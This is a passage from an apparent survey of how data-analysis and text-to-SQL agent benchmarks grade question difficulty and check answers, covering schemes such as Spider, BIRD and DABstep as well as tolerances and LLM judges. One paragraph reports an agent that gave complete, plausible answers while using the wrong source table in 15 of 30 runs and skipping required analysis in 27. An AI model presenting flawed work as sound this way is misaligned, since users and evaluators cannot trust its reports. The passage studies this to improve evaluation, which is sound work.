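Under these rules, adding a clause to a query can lower its difficulty grade. A query for the total and average number of beds in each district's open clinics has two clause points (`WHERE` and `GROUP BY`) and two repeat points (one for selecting several columns and one for using two aggregates). No row of the table covers that combination, so the query is graded extra hard. If the query also sorts the districts, it has three clause points and is graded hard instead.

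*LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL* (Sutanto, Kenrick and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of these rules to 1,079 generated queries about aircraft maintenance. Its published table swaps the limits for nesting and repeats, so a query with one `UNION` and nothing else would be medium, whereas Spider rates it hard.

Spider 2.0 grades difficulty by the length of the reference query. A query with fewer than 80 tokens (words or symbols) is easy, one with 80 to 159 is medium, and a longer one is hard. This gives 160 easy, 279 medium and 193 hard tasks.

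*BIRD-Persona* (Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026), an extension of BIRD's development set, uses a continuous score. The score is the sum of eight counts from the reference query: distinct columns, tables, filter conditions, joins, aggregates, functions applied to single values, named subqueries (defined with `WITH`) and nested subqueries. Scores range from 2 to 50, with a median of 11 and the middle half between 8 and 13. The counts have equal weight, so one more column adds as much to the score as one more nested subquery.

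All of these grades depend on how the annotator wrote the query. For example, the first section's query for North's share of open beds uses a `CASE` expression and returns two totals, North's beds and all beds, which the agent then divides. Under Spider's rules it is medium, because it has one clause point (`WHERE`) and two repeat points (two selected columns and two aggregates). Its structural score is 7, from three columns, one table, one condition and two aggregates. An annotator could have reached the same answer by dividing the results of two nested queries, one for North's beds and one for all beds, but that would make the question extra hard and raise its structural score to 11. Neither version's grades are a good measure of the work for an agent that loads the table into Python.

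### Asking people

BIRD treats the complexity of the SQL as only part of a question's difficulty. Annotators also rated how hard it is to understand the question, match it to the schema and apply outside knowledge. Experts then used the ratings to sort the questions into three levels. The development set has 925 simple, 465 moderate and 144 challenging questions.

These labels partly track the structure of the queries. Hill and colleagues calculated the average structural score at each level for the 11 databases in the set, and it rises from simple to moderate to challenging in ten of them. The exception is the toxicology database, where challenging questions average 11 and moderate ones 12. The levels also mean different things in different databases. Simple questions about the Czech bank average 13, more than the challenging ones about toxicology. The raters may have been responding to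 something the query doesn't capture, such as unfamiliar chemistry, or they may have applied different standards to each database.

Raters can agree fairly well when they have explicit criteria. For FDABench, Wang and colleagues adapted BIRD's approach and had experts rate difficulty by the complexity of the SQL, the variety of sources, the depth of reasoning and the knowledge required. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was above 0.78. This shows that the experts applied the criteria consistently, but they could still be wrong about what agents find hard.

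### Counting steps and sources

DABstep grades tasks as easy or hard. Egg and colleagues describe an easy task as one that mostly needs a single main dataset and little documentation. A hard task typically needs several sources, an understanding of rules explained in a manual, and several stages of processing. In their examples, an easy question takes at least three steps and a hard one at least six. The benchmark has 72 easy tasks and 378 hard ones (84%). Egg and colleagues chose this balance to reflect the work of professional analysts, and they intend the easy tasks as basic checks.

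FDABench's criteria include the number of sources as well as the SQL. Of its 2,007 tasks, 396 are easy, 666 medium and 945 hard.

Counting steps suits agents better than counting keywords, because it includes work done outside the database. But the number of steps depends on the agent. In the runs on DAB described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more than twice as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 on the same questions.

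### Grading two clinic questions

The question about North's share of open beds needs one table, one filter and one division. The fully worded question about composite scores needs all three tables. A reference query for it could be:

```sql
WITH b AS (
  SELECT d.district, SUM(c.beds) * 1000.0 / d.population AS rate
  FROM districts d JOIN clinics c ON c.district = d.district
  WHERE c.status = 'open'
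  GROUP BY d.district, d.population ),
s AS (
  SELECT c.district, AVG(i.score) AS score
  FROM clinics c JOIN inspections i ON i.clinic_id = c.clinic_id
  WHERE i.year = 2025
  GROUP BY c.district ),
r AS (
  SELECT b.district,
    (rate - MIN(rate) OVER ()) / (MAX(rate) OVER () - MIN(rate) OVER ()) AS x1,
    (score - MIN(score) OVER ()) / (MAX(score) OVER () - MIN(score) OVER ()) AS x2
  FROM b JOIN s ON s.district = b.district )
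SELECT district, 0.6 * x1 + 0.4 * x2 AS total
FROM r
ORDER BY total DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The first two named subqueries compute the indicators, the third rescales them, and the last part applies the weights. The query returns South and 0.73. Its structural score is 26, the total of seven columns, three tables, two conditions, three joins, eight aggregates and three named subqueries.

| Scheme | Share of open beds | Composite score |
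|---|---|---|
| Spider's counts | medium | extra hard |
| Spider 2.0's length | easy (22 tokens) | medium (about 120 tokens), or hard if punctuation counts separately |
| BIRD-Persona's score | 7, below most tasks | 26, well above most tasks |
| BIRD's criteria | simple | moderate or challenging, depending on the raters |
| DABstep's criteria | easy | hard by its steps, easy by its lack of documentation |
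| FDABench's criteria | no grade | no grade |

FDABench would exclude both questions because it includes only tasks that need a database and another source, such as a document. The other schemes all grade the composite question as harder, but they differ on how hard it is.

The disagreement is greater when the difficulty lies outside the query. In the earlier example, only a memo states that official bed figures exclude closed clinics. The correct query for North's share is the same as before, so every grade based on the query is unchanged. The question becomes harder by DABstep's criteria, because the agent has to find the rule in a document and apply it.

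### Measuring failure

Builders can avoid judging difficulty by running agents on the question and counting how often they fail. If an agent succeeds in *n* of *k* runs, the question's difficulty for that agent is

*d* = 1 − *n*/*k*

Difficulty can be graded as the share of runs that fail, so a question answered correctly in four of five runs has a difficulty of 0.2. This share reflects every source of difficulty, including those that nobody thought to count.

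Five runs leave a lot of uncertainty, however. By the Wilson formula from the previous section, four successes in five give a 95% interval of 38% to 96% for the success rate, so the true difficulty could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.62. A grade of 0.2 barely distinguishes a question that the agent answers correctly half the time from one that it answers correctly 95% of the time, because the first produces exactly four successes in five about 16% of the time and the second about 20% of the time. Even five successes in five are compatible with a success rate as low as 57%. Estimating a difficulty near 0.2 to within 0.1 would take about 60 runs.

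When difficulty is measured by failure rate, it also depends on what the harness lets the agent use. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 on SynthCorp's 256 tasks. It failed 45% of the time when it received only the schema and could not explore, 29% when it also received the most relevant document, and 11% when it could explore the files over several steps.

A hybrid score combines measured failure with structure. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-SQL*, study the related task of rewriting a slow query so that it runs faster and returns the same result. They tried each item of their benchmark on a small reference model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and computed

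*S*_emp = 1 − (EX + R-VES)/2

*S*_hybrid = 0.7 *S*_emp + 0.3 *S*_struct

Here EX measures whether the rewrite is correct, R-VES gives correct rewrites a higher score the faster they run, and *S*_struct is a normalised score for the length and structure of the slow query. Of the 300 PostgreSQL items, the 90 with the lowest hybrid scores are labelled simple, the next 135 moderate and the top 75 challenging.

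Under these weights, every item the model failed should rank as harder than every item it solved, and structure should matter only within each group. A failed item gets 0 for EX and R-VES, so its hybrid score is at least 0.7. An item the model rewrote correctly has an *S*_emp of at most 0.5, so its hybrid score is at most 0.65. In the published results, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 169 of the 300 items, so the 90 simple items should all be ones it solved, yet it failed 31 of them. The runs used for grading probably differed from those in the published results, and repeating the grading would probably move many items to another level.

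### Building difficulty in

SynthCorp's composite tasks combine several complications, such as a rule in a memo and a column that older rows lack. The software removes one complication at a time and keeps a question only if each removal changes the answer. This confirms that an agent has to account for every complication, but not that agents find them hard.

Zhang and colleagues report scores for 11 composite tasks with several rules in Retail-1000, the largest simulated company. With search tools, Opus 5.5 answered correctly in 91% of runs on these tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 76% and the small Gemma 4 model in 33%. On all 62 Retail-1000 tasks, the figures were 89%, 71% and 35%. The composites were thus no harder than the rest, at least on this small sample.

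Opus attempted each of the 11 composite tasks three times and failed 3 of the 33 runs. It failed every run of the question about Bronze loyalty members, in which a later event had overwritten the figures. If that question is one of the 11, it accounts for all three failures. The kind of complication evidently mattered more than the number, because this question required the agent to suspect that a table that looked current was wrong for the relevant date.

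### Do the grades predict results?

Difficulty grades predict accuracy to some extent, especially for weaker models. MAC-SQL, a GPT-4 system, answered 66% of BIRD's simple questions correctly, 53% of the moderate ones and 40% of the challenging ones. On BIRD-Persona, nine models averaged 75% accuracy at writing SQL for questions with structural scores up to 10, 67% for scores from 11 to 20, and 47% for higher scores.

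DABstep's two levels differ far more. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 76% on the easy tasks and 15% on the hard ones in early 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about the same on the easy tasks (78%) but only 5% on the hard ones, so the easy tasks alone would not have separated the two models. However, Egg and colleagues made the 378 hard tasks by varying 23 core questions, for example by changing the merchant or the month. If the variants were independent, the 95% interval for o4-mini's hard score would be 11% to 18%. If an agent tended to get all variants of a core question right or all wrong, there would be only about 23 independent results and the interval would be roughly 5% to 34%.

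Diff-SQL's levels also predict failures by models that had no part in setting them. The table gives the share of rewrites that failed to run or returned a different result:

| Model | Simple | Moderate | Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (the reference model) | 34% | 44% | 55% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36% | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 17% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 27% |
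| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 20% |

Every model failed most often on the challenging items. Opus 4.5 failed only one of the 90 simple items and two of the 135 moderate ones, so those two levels were about equally difficult for it.

On FDABench, 12 of 13 systems scored lower on hard single-choice questions than on easy ones. The exception, Palimpzest, scored 18% on easy questions and 38% on hard ones. The pattern is less consistent for reports, where three systems scored higher on hard tasks than on easy ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that one of them, Teable, benefits because planning in advance helps with complex tasks. The marking could also explain the higher scores, since the criteria that count towards a report's score change with the complexity of the task. Scores at different levels may therefore not be on the same scale.

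The wording of a question can affect its difficulty more than the structure of its query. Hill and colleagues had each BIRD question rewritten in a business style, such as "What share of beds in open clinics is in North?", and in a technical style that names the tables, columns and values. The reference query and its structural score stay the same. Averaged over the nine models, SQL accuracy was 56% on the business versions, 63% on BIRD's original wording and 89% on the technical versions.

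To separate the two effects, they fitted a logistic regression for each model:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*W* + *b*₂*S* + …

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *W* measures how closely the question's words match the names and values in the reference query, and *S* is the structural score. *W* and *S* are in standard deviations. The remaining terms cover the form of the schema, the choice between SQL and Python, and differences between individual questions and databases. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *b*₁ is 2.02 and *b*₂ is −0.53. If it had a 50% chance on an average question, increasing *S* by one standard deviation would lower that to 37%, and increasing *W* by one standard deviation would raise it to 88%. Wording had a larger effect than structure for all nine models.

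An agent has much less to work out when a question names every column and condition. A question with a short reference query can therefore be hard when the asker uses ordinary business language.

Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) object in *SQLSpace* that difficulty labels aren't standardised across benchmarks, so the same label can mean different things. For example, Spider-style rules grade 233 of the aircraft-maintenance queries as extra hard, although the database has only two tables and an agent hardly needs to search for data.

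Srikanth and colleagues instead describe each item by 187 yes-or-no features, such as "includes a subquery" or "requires domain knowledge". They group similar items from different benchmarks and compare 13 models on each group. All the models struggled with two of the groups, but cheaper models beat more expensive ones on several others. A single difficulty scale would hide the second result, because which questions are harder depends on the model. The features are noisy because GPT-4o assigned them, and two of the researchers judged its assignments correct 73% of the time on a sample of 250.

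Results on joins are further evidence against fixed difficulty labels. Brown expected the 83 questions that need ClickHouse's Salesforce tables to separate the models, because each requires a chain of joins. Most of the recent models did about as well on these questions as on the rest, and the gap was wider mainly for smaller and older models. Even allowing for the hard questions that the three-model vote removed, this suggests that the number of joins is a poor guide to difficulty for strong models.

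On DAB, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on the film questions despite their long chains of joins, while no agent solved the patent questions, whose dates come in many formats. Spider's difficulty rules count each join but don't count inconsistent dates.

### Keeping a set neither trivial nor impossible

A question that every agent answers correctly does not help to rank them, and neither does one that every agent fails. If a share *p* of agents answer a question correctly, the chance that two agents picked at random get different results is about

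2*p*(1 − *p*)

The chance that one of two randomly chosen agents answers a question correctly and the other doesn't is 50% when half of all agents succeed on it, 18% when 90% do, and 2% when 99% do. A benchmark therefore separates agents best when most of its questions are of medium difficulty for them. A few very easy questions are still useful for detecting a broken setup. If a capable model fails all of DABstep's easy tasks, the cause is more likely to be the harness than the model.

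Benchmark builders remove trivial questions mostly by ruling out shortcuts. Wang and colleagues kept 2,007 of 4,127 candidate questions, and nearly half of those they rejected could be answered from the database or the documents alone. Egg and colleagues designed DABstep's hard tasks so that no single run of code could answer them, and varied the parameters partly to make lucky guesses less useful.

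Impossible questions are harder to recognise, because a question that agents always fail may be either very hard or faulty. In SynthCorp, all three models failed the same three tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked the failed runs by hand and found that in 53 of the 54, the model had computed the right answer but in a form that the checker rejected. These tasks had a measured difficulty of 1 even though the models could solve them.

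ClickHouse drops a question when its three models all disagree. SynthCorp's builders can instead check a reference answer against their log, so they can keep questions that agents always fail. One example is the question about Bronze members, which DeepSeek also failed in all 12 runs.

Selecting questions that current agents fail also makes the questions look harder than they are. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the builders run each question five times and keep those with at most one success. They will keep about 19 questions, which appear to have a difficulty of at least 0.8. In a second set of five runs, the agent will answer these questions correctly about half the time. Builders can avoid this error by using one set of runs to select questions and another to grade them.

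A relative grade also depends on the other items in the benchmark. Lin and colleagues cut their ranked list at fixed positions, so a quarter of the PostgreSQL items are challenging by definition. If they replaced the simplest items with harder ones, some unchanged items would move from challenging to moderate.

### Why a grade expires

A grade based on the reference query stays the same as models improve, but it becomes a less reliable sign of difficulty. Joins were once a reasonable sign, and in Brown's results they still are for older and smaller models. A measured grade goes out of date more directly, because it describes how particular models did with particular tools. DABstep's scores on its hard tasks date from early 2025, and a model from late 2026 would probably do much better on them.

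Questions also become easier when models have seen them in training. Brown gave each model the first 60% of a question and measured how closely its continuation matched the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. His top-ranked model scored 0.69 on Spider's development set, 0.43 on its training set and 0.17 on its test set, which became public only in 2024. On ClickHouse's private questions it scored 0.06, about what chance overlap between words would produce. A rising score on Spider's development questions can come partly from memory.

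To slow this down, Egg and colleagues hide most of DABstep's answers and release only a small set for developers. They could also produce new variants of the core questions, which would make memorised answers useless but not a memorised method. Zhang and colleagues go further and generate a new company with new questions, but those questions then need their own difficulty grades.

Difficulty grades are easiest to interpret when builders also publish the models, the harness, the number of runs and the date. A difficulty of 0.2 from five runs of one 2025 model is only a rough estimate of how hard the question is for that model. Builders who rerun the same questions on a few current models each year can replace the questions that have become trivial, while keeping enough of the old ones to compare new models with earlier ones.

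## How an agent's answer is checked

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false accept) or reject a right one (a false reject). Loosening the rules usually removes false rejects and adds false accepts, so benchmark builders choose rules to suit what the agent returns. If the agent returns a table, a program can compare it with the correct table row by row. If the agent returns a sentence, the program first has to find the answer in it. A person or a language model usually has to judge a recommendation.

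### Comparing query results

Text-to-SQL benchmarks usually run the system's query and the reference query on the same database and compare what comes back. The score is execution accuracy:

EX = (1/*N*) Σ [*R*(*Q*ᵢ) = *R*(*Q̂*ᵢ)]

Here *N* is the number of questions, *R*(*Q*ᵢ) is the result of the reference query, *R*(*Q̂*ᵢ) is the result of the system's query, and the bracket is 1 if the two results are equal and 0 otherwise. Differently written queries can all count as correct, because only their results are compared.

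Someone still has to decide when two results are equal. Researchers at IBM, Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, point out that existing scripts differ on this, so scores from different scripts may not be comparable. The clinic database shows what depends on each decision:

| Decision | A strict rule can reject | A loose rule can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Column order and names | total beds before North's beds, correctly labelled | the right two numbers with their labels swapped |
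| Extra or missing columns | clinics listed with their districts as well as their identifiers | district names without the bed totals the question asked for |
| Row order | the right districts in another order, when no ranking was requested | a ranking with last place first |
| Repeated rows | North listed twice among the districts with open clinics | a list of bed numbers that drops one of two clinics with 30 beds |
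| Empty results | a correct finding that no clinic qualifies | a misspelled filter that also returns nothing |

IBM's toolkit computes more than twelve metrics, so a researcher can see how much a score depends on the rules for checking answers. Its basic metric requires an exact match and checks the row order if the query sorts its results. A second metric counts only non-empty results. The most lenient of the three also allows missing or extra columns, since a request to "list customers" could mean their names, their identifiers or both. The toolkit also accepts several reference queries for one question, which handles ambiguity more precisely when the benchmark's builders know which readings are valid.

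Another mode replaces the `SELECT` clause of the system's query with the reference query's and runs the modified query. This tests whether the tables, joins and filters are right, regardless of the columns the system chose. It works badly for derived indicators. For example, the reference query for North's share of open beds has both sums in its `SELECT` clause, so a system that averaged the beds instead of adding them would pass.

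### Queries that agree by accident

Two queries can ask different things and still return the same result on a particular database. Suppose the question is "How many clinics had an inspection in 2025?" The reference query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT clinic_id) FROM inspections WHERE year = 2025;
```

It returns 4. One agent forgets the year and counts every clinic that has ever had an inspection. Another counts the open clinics and never looks at the inspections. Both get 4 as well, and execution accuracy marks both correct. One extra row in the database is enough to expose each mistake:

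| Database | Reference | No year filter | Open clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original tables | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| With a 2024 inspection of C5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| With a new open clinic, C6, and no inspection of it | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The agent that counted open clinics still passes on the second database, and the agent that left out the year passes on the third. Both would fail on a database that contained both new rows.

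*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generates such databases automatically. It starts from the reference query's logical plan, the sequence of operations the database carries out, such as a filter, a join and a count. For each operation, it lists behaviours that the test data should trigger. A filter, for example, needs rows that pass and rows that fail, and a join needs rows with and without a match. ParSEval turns the list into constraints, and a solver finds rows that satisfy them. ParSEval then runs both queries on the generated databases and shows the user any database on which their results differ.

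Chen and colleagues define two queries as equivalent under a set of assumptions Γ if

*Q*(*D*) = *Q̂*(*D*) for every database *D* that satisfies Γ

The assumptions are rules such as "every inspection refers to an existing clinic". A single disagreement proves that the queries differ, but agreement on all the databases ParSEval generates is only evidence that they are the same, because no program can try every database.

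Assumptions about the data also affect the verdict. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the reference query counts a county's schools with `COUNT(School)`, where `School` is the name column, and the system's query uses `COUNT(CDSCode)`, the school's identifier. `COUNT` skips missing values, so for three schools, one without a name, the reference returns 2 and the system's query returns 3. If names can never be missing, the two queries are equivalent. If they can, the system's query gives the better count of schools, but a checker that treats the reference as correct would reject it.

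*SpotIt* (2025) reports the same difficulty on a larger scale. To find out how far ordinary testing overstates accuracy, it checks queries by formal verification, which reasons about them mathematically instead of running them on a fixed test database. It found wrong queries that testing had passed, but a significant portion of the mismatches came from faulty reference queries or ambiguous questions. A stricter checker therefore still depends on correct reference queries, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, judged 52.1% of those they sampled from BIRD's training set to be incorrect.

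Checkers that compare only final answers can just as easily accept a flawed analysis that gives the right answer by chance, and a benchmark such as DAB has only one fixed copy of each dataset. This is much more likely when the answer is a small count than when it is a total of several million dollars.

### Finding the answer in free text

Agents often return a paragraph with several numbers in it. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, measured how well automatic checkers cope with this. They gave 153 questions with numeric answers to LAMBDA, an agent system for data analysis, and one person read every transcript and found 72 answers correct. They then tried three checkers on the same transcripts:

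| Checker | Correct answers recognised | Score it would give the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the output and allow a 2% difference | 19 of 72 (26%) | 12% |
| Find the passage that shares most words with the question, take up to three numbers from it and allow 2% | 62 of 72 (86%) | 41% |
| Where that fails, have GPT-4o-mini find the intended answer and allow 3% | 70 of 72 (97%) | 46% |

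The agent's true score was 47%, but the crudest checker would have marked three-quarters of its correct answers wrong. LAMBDA ends its turns with numbered suggestions for next steps, so a rule that takes the last number picks up one of the list numbers instead of the answer. None of the checkers accepted any of the 81 wrong answers. The comparison probably makes the model-based checker look more accurate than it is, because the person grading the answers could see the automatic grades and applied the same 3% rule.

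These results also depend on prompting the agent again for a single number whenever its answer was missing or unclear. Without this follow-up, the second checker recognised 24% of the correct answers and the third recognised 35%.

Some benchmarks instead require the answer in a fixed form. *AskWearables* (2026), which tests agents on data from fitness trackers, counts an answer only if the final message has a line beginning "ANSWER:". The line was missing from 40 runs under one experimental condition and from 2 under another. The rule is easy to apply, but a difference in scores between the two conditions could partly reflect how often the agent included the line.

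### DAB's scripts

DAB accepts free-form text. Each question's checking script converts the response to lower case, removes stray spaces and looks for the reference answer inside it. Ma and colleagues use different rules for different types of answer, and each rule has its own weak point:

| Type of answer | Rule | A wrong response that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Number | some number in the response is close enough to the reference | "25%, or 33.3% without closed clinics", when the answer is 33.3% |
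| Name | the name appears in the response | "North has the most open beds, followed by East", when the answer is East |
| Name with variants | the spelling is close enough to the reference | "South Clinic" for "North Clinic" |
| Set | every member appears | all five clinics, when the answer is three of them |
| Dictionary | every key appears, with its value nearby | "South 60, East 20", when South has 20 beds and East 60 |

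The rule for variants uses Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. On average, scripts that use it accept a distance of up to 20% of the answer's length. That limit allows a fund's name with or without its ticker symbol, as in "Vanguard S&P 500 ETF VOO". It also allows "South Clinic" when the answer is "North Clinic", because the two differ by two characters out of 12, or 17%. The dictionary example passes if the script searches about a dozen characters on either side of each key, because the 20 after "East" is also close to "South".

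Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a response passes if it contains the complete correct answer, even if it also contains wrong information. They accept this to keep the scoring automatic and repeatable.

When the answer is a set, DAB's rule therefore detects missing items but not extra ones. For the earlier question of which clinics scored below 85 at their latest inspection, the correct answer is C2, C3 and C4. If an agent filters by score too early and adds C1, the rule accepts its list, but if a faulty join drops C3, the agent fails. If the benchmark required a specific answer format, a simple script could detect the extra clinic without a model judge.

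Scripts also reject right answers written in a form that nobody anticipated, such as "a third" for 33.3%. In DAB, two of the researchers test every script and widen it when they find a valid form that it misses, which mostly removes these false rejections. In SynthCorp, which simulates companies, three questions looked impossible mainly because the checker rejected the form of the answers.

### How close a number has to be

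A tolerance is the largest difference from the reference that a checker accepts. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test for agents that analyse biological data, uses two common kinds. If *x* is the agent's number, *r* the reference and *ε* the tolerance, the answer passes when

absolute: |*x* − *r*| ≤ *ε*

relative: |*x* − *r*| / |*r*| ≤ *ε*

The benchmark's builders set the allowed error based on how much reasonable choices can change the result. In one example, an agent's count may differ from the reference answer of 1,374,915 cells by up to 50, because applying the filters in a different order can add or remove a few cells.

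Many benchmarks treat counts more strictly than amounts. In the 107-question test of a company's agent, Sikaria required counts to be exact and allowed amounts to differ by 0.5%. Rounding can explain a small difference in revenue, but a count that is off by one usually means the agent included an extra record or missed one. *AskWearables* also requires exact counts of workouts, but allows a difference of 2% for steps and 3% for average sleep.

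To see what a tolerance accepts, suppose a larger health authority has 12,000 beds in open clinics, 4,000 of them in North, so North's share is 33.33%. Closed clinics in other districts have another 300 beds.

| Answer | Where it comes from | Difference | Exact match | 0.5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | correct, rounded to one decimal | 0.1% | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| 33% | correct, rounded to a whole number | 1% | rejected | rejected | accepted |
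| 32.5% | wrong, includes closed clinics | 2.5% | rejected | rejected | accepted |

A checker with a 2% tolerance would grade these three answers correctly. But if the closed clinics had only 100 beds, the wrong share would be 33.1%, which is closer to the reference than the correct share rounded to 33%. Any tolerance that accepted 33% would then also accept the wrong share. The question therefore has to specify the number of decimals, as DABstep's guidance does.

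Medians raise the same problem. If including the closed clinics moves the median from 40 beds to 41, the answer is 2.5% off and passes under a 3% tolerance. When the two middle values are close together, a wide tolerance also accepts medians calculated using either common definition, which may be what the builders want.

LongDA, the benchmark of survey questions by Li and colleagues, has an even wider tolerance of 5% or 1 unit, whichever is larger. The 1-unit allowance is very large relative to a small rate. An agent that averaged the three districts' rates and returned 1.4 beds per 1,000 people would pass against a reference of 1.2, despite an error of 17%.

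One question in *Argo-Bench* shows why it matters whether a checker allows a tolerance and how wide that tolerance is. The question asks how many location reports a courier app sent in January. The app reports every half hour while a courier is idle, but the warehouse keeps only the hourly reports. Of 47 completed runs, 29 returned the number of stored reports, 13,575,751, which is 6.6% below the reference of 14,541,453. The benchmark's 1% tolerance rejected all 29, but a 10% tolerance would have accepted them. In the only run that passed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 estimated the number of missing reports from gaps in their identification numbers. An exact-match rule would probably have rejected that estimate.

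At the other extreme, *LongDS-Bench* (2026) instructs its judge to accept only an exact numerical match, ignoring trailing zeros, so an answer of 33.3 is marked wrong if the reference is 33.33. This rule is reasonable only if the question specifies the precision.

Signs and units also cause false rejects. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) found faults of this kind in the official checker of MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports, and replaced its rules. By default, the new rules require counts to match exactly, percentages to one decimal place, per-share amounts to two decimal places, and other computed figures to two significant digits. If the checker rounds both numbers to two significant digits before comparing them, it would accept 1,351 for 1,449, because both become 1,400, but reject 1,451, which becomes 1,500.

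An agent can also get close to the right number using the wrong data. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes a question about how first-quarter revenue had changed from the year before. The agent's revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the reference, close enough to pass under Sikaria's rule for amounts, but they came from a table that the company doesn't treat as authoritative. That table could differ from the authoritative one by much more in another quarter. The agent gave a complete and plausible answer in all 30 finance runs, but a check of its recorded steps found that it had used the wrong source table in 15 runs and skipped part of the required analysis in 27.

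### Language models as judges

A language model can recognise a correct answer even in a form that a checking script wasn't written to handle. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and gave it the question, the schema, and the queries and result rows of both the reference and the system. The judge returned a strict verdict and an "analytical" one. The strict verdict ignores column order and differences under 1%. The analytical verdict also accepts a decimal for a percentage, an extra row for uncategorised items, or a breakdown that adds up to the reference. For example, if the reference answer is 120 open beds, a breakdown of 40, 20 and 60 fails the strict test but passes the analytical one.

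The researchers use the analytical verdict as their main measure because it is closer to how a human analyst would mark an answer. Their judge belongs to the same model family as two of the three models tested. They argue that any favouritism should affect both results equally, because they compare each model with itself, with and without a semantic layer. The researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic layers.

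ClickHouse's checker has more stages, as Brown describes:

1. A column-linking step works out which of the agent's columns correspond to which reference columns, since one result may call a column `total_dollar_usage` and another `monthly_spend`.
2. A program lines up the rows and compares the values within a numeric tolerance.
3. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, receive the outcome of that comparison as authoritative evidence, together with the agent's written conclusion.
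4. The majority decides. If all three disagree, the result is a tie.

Of the result sets scored, 84.9% match the reference only through the columns linked in the first stage, so a checker that required identical column names would have rejected them. Linking can also go wrong. In the clinic database, North, South and East have 2, 1 and 1 open clinics and the same numbers of inspected clinics, so a step that linked columns by their values would treat the two counts as the same measure.

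Brown also tested whether judges favour models from their own company. OpenAI's judge was the most lenient and Google's the strictest, so he first subtracted each judge's average approval rate from its approval rate for each company's models. Suppose a judge approves 70% of all answers and 75% of those from its own company's models, a difference of 5 points. If the other judges approve the same company's answers 4 points more often than their own averages, the first judge's bias is 5 − 4 = 1 point. The three measured biases were +0.9, 0 and +1.2 points, too small to change many majority votes.

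This is good evidence against favouritism, but it doesn't measure how often the jury is right. All three judges could accept the same plausible mistake. They also share the verdict from stage 2, which makes their votes more alike and could hide some bias. It also isn't entirely clear who sits on the jury. Brown writes that the panel excludes the agent's own model family, but the audit relies on judges' votes on agents from their own families, so the rule may exclude only the model being tested.

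### Written marking guides

Hex uses a single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a detailed guide for each task. The judge can read the agent's whole conversation, anything the agent produced and, where there is one, the expected dataset. It runs three times on each answer, and Hex takes the majority verdict. The three runs agreed 96% of the time.

That figure measures consistency, and a judge that misread a guide the same way three times would agree with itself perfectly. Hex's staff provided better evidence of accuracy. When some models scored worse at higher effort settings, they regraded every run by hand and found that the drop was real. Hex's judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also one of the models Hex ranks, so it grades its own answers. Hex and ClickHouse both sell analytics products, and their test questions are private, so outsiders can't rerun either judge on the original answers.

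A judge following a guide can penalise faults that a script would miss. One Hex task concerns a customer who paid $92,000 for a year and cancelled four days later, but keeps access until the end of the paid year. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5 established this, then offered the cancellation date as another possible end of access. DAB's rule would accept such a response because it contains the right date, whereas Hex severely penalises confusing answers. However, the judge has to decide how much hedging is too much, and careful people could disagree about that.

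Varadharajan and colleagues also use a scoring guide with points for separate qualities of a query, including 35 for answering every part of the question. The judge's overall assessment determines whether the query is correct, so a query can lose points and still count as correct.

### Scoring refusals

For some questions, the right response is to decline or to ask for more information, which an ordinary answer key cannot represent. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) describes test cases where the reference answer is a description of good behaviour, such as recognising that a date is in the future and not inventing a figure for it. Checkers that compare text give responses to these cases scores close to zero, because no response repeats the description word for word.

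*GROUND* (2026) sorts the expected behaviours into five types, which the clinic database could illustrate like this:

| Expected behaviour | Question |
|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | "Which district is doing best?" |
| Reject the measure | "What is North's patient satisfaction score?" |
| Reject an unknown object | "How many beds does clinic C9 have?" |
| Reject the breakdown | "Show beds by age of building" |
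| Refuse for security reasons | a request for records that the user may not see |

The benchmark's builders ran their 100 reference answers through its checkers, and all passed. This rules out one kind of false rejection but doesn't test whether the checkers would accept wrong answers.

*AskWearables* accepts only "unknown" when the data can't support an answer, such as a weekly step total with three days missing. If the data support an answer but a cautious agent might reasonably decline to give it, the benchmark accepts either that answer or "unknown". In the clinic database, East's mean inspection score for 2025 might be such a case, since it is based on one clinic. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) includes two questions about information that no system in its simulated company holds, and drops a question from any scenario where a tie means there is no single correct answer.

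The scoring rule determines whether guessing pays. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. An agent with a chance *p* of being right gains by answering if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

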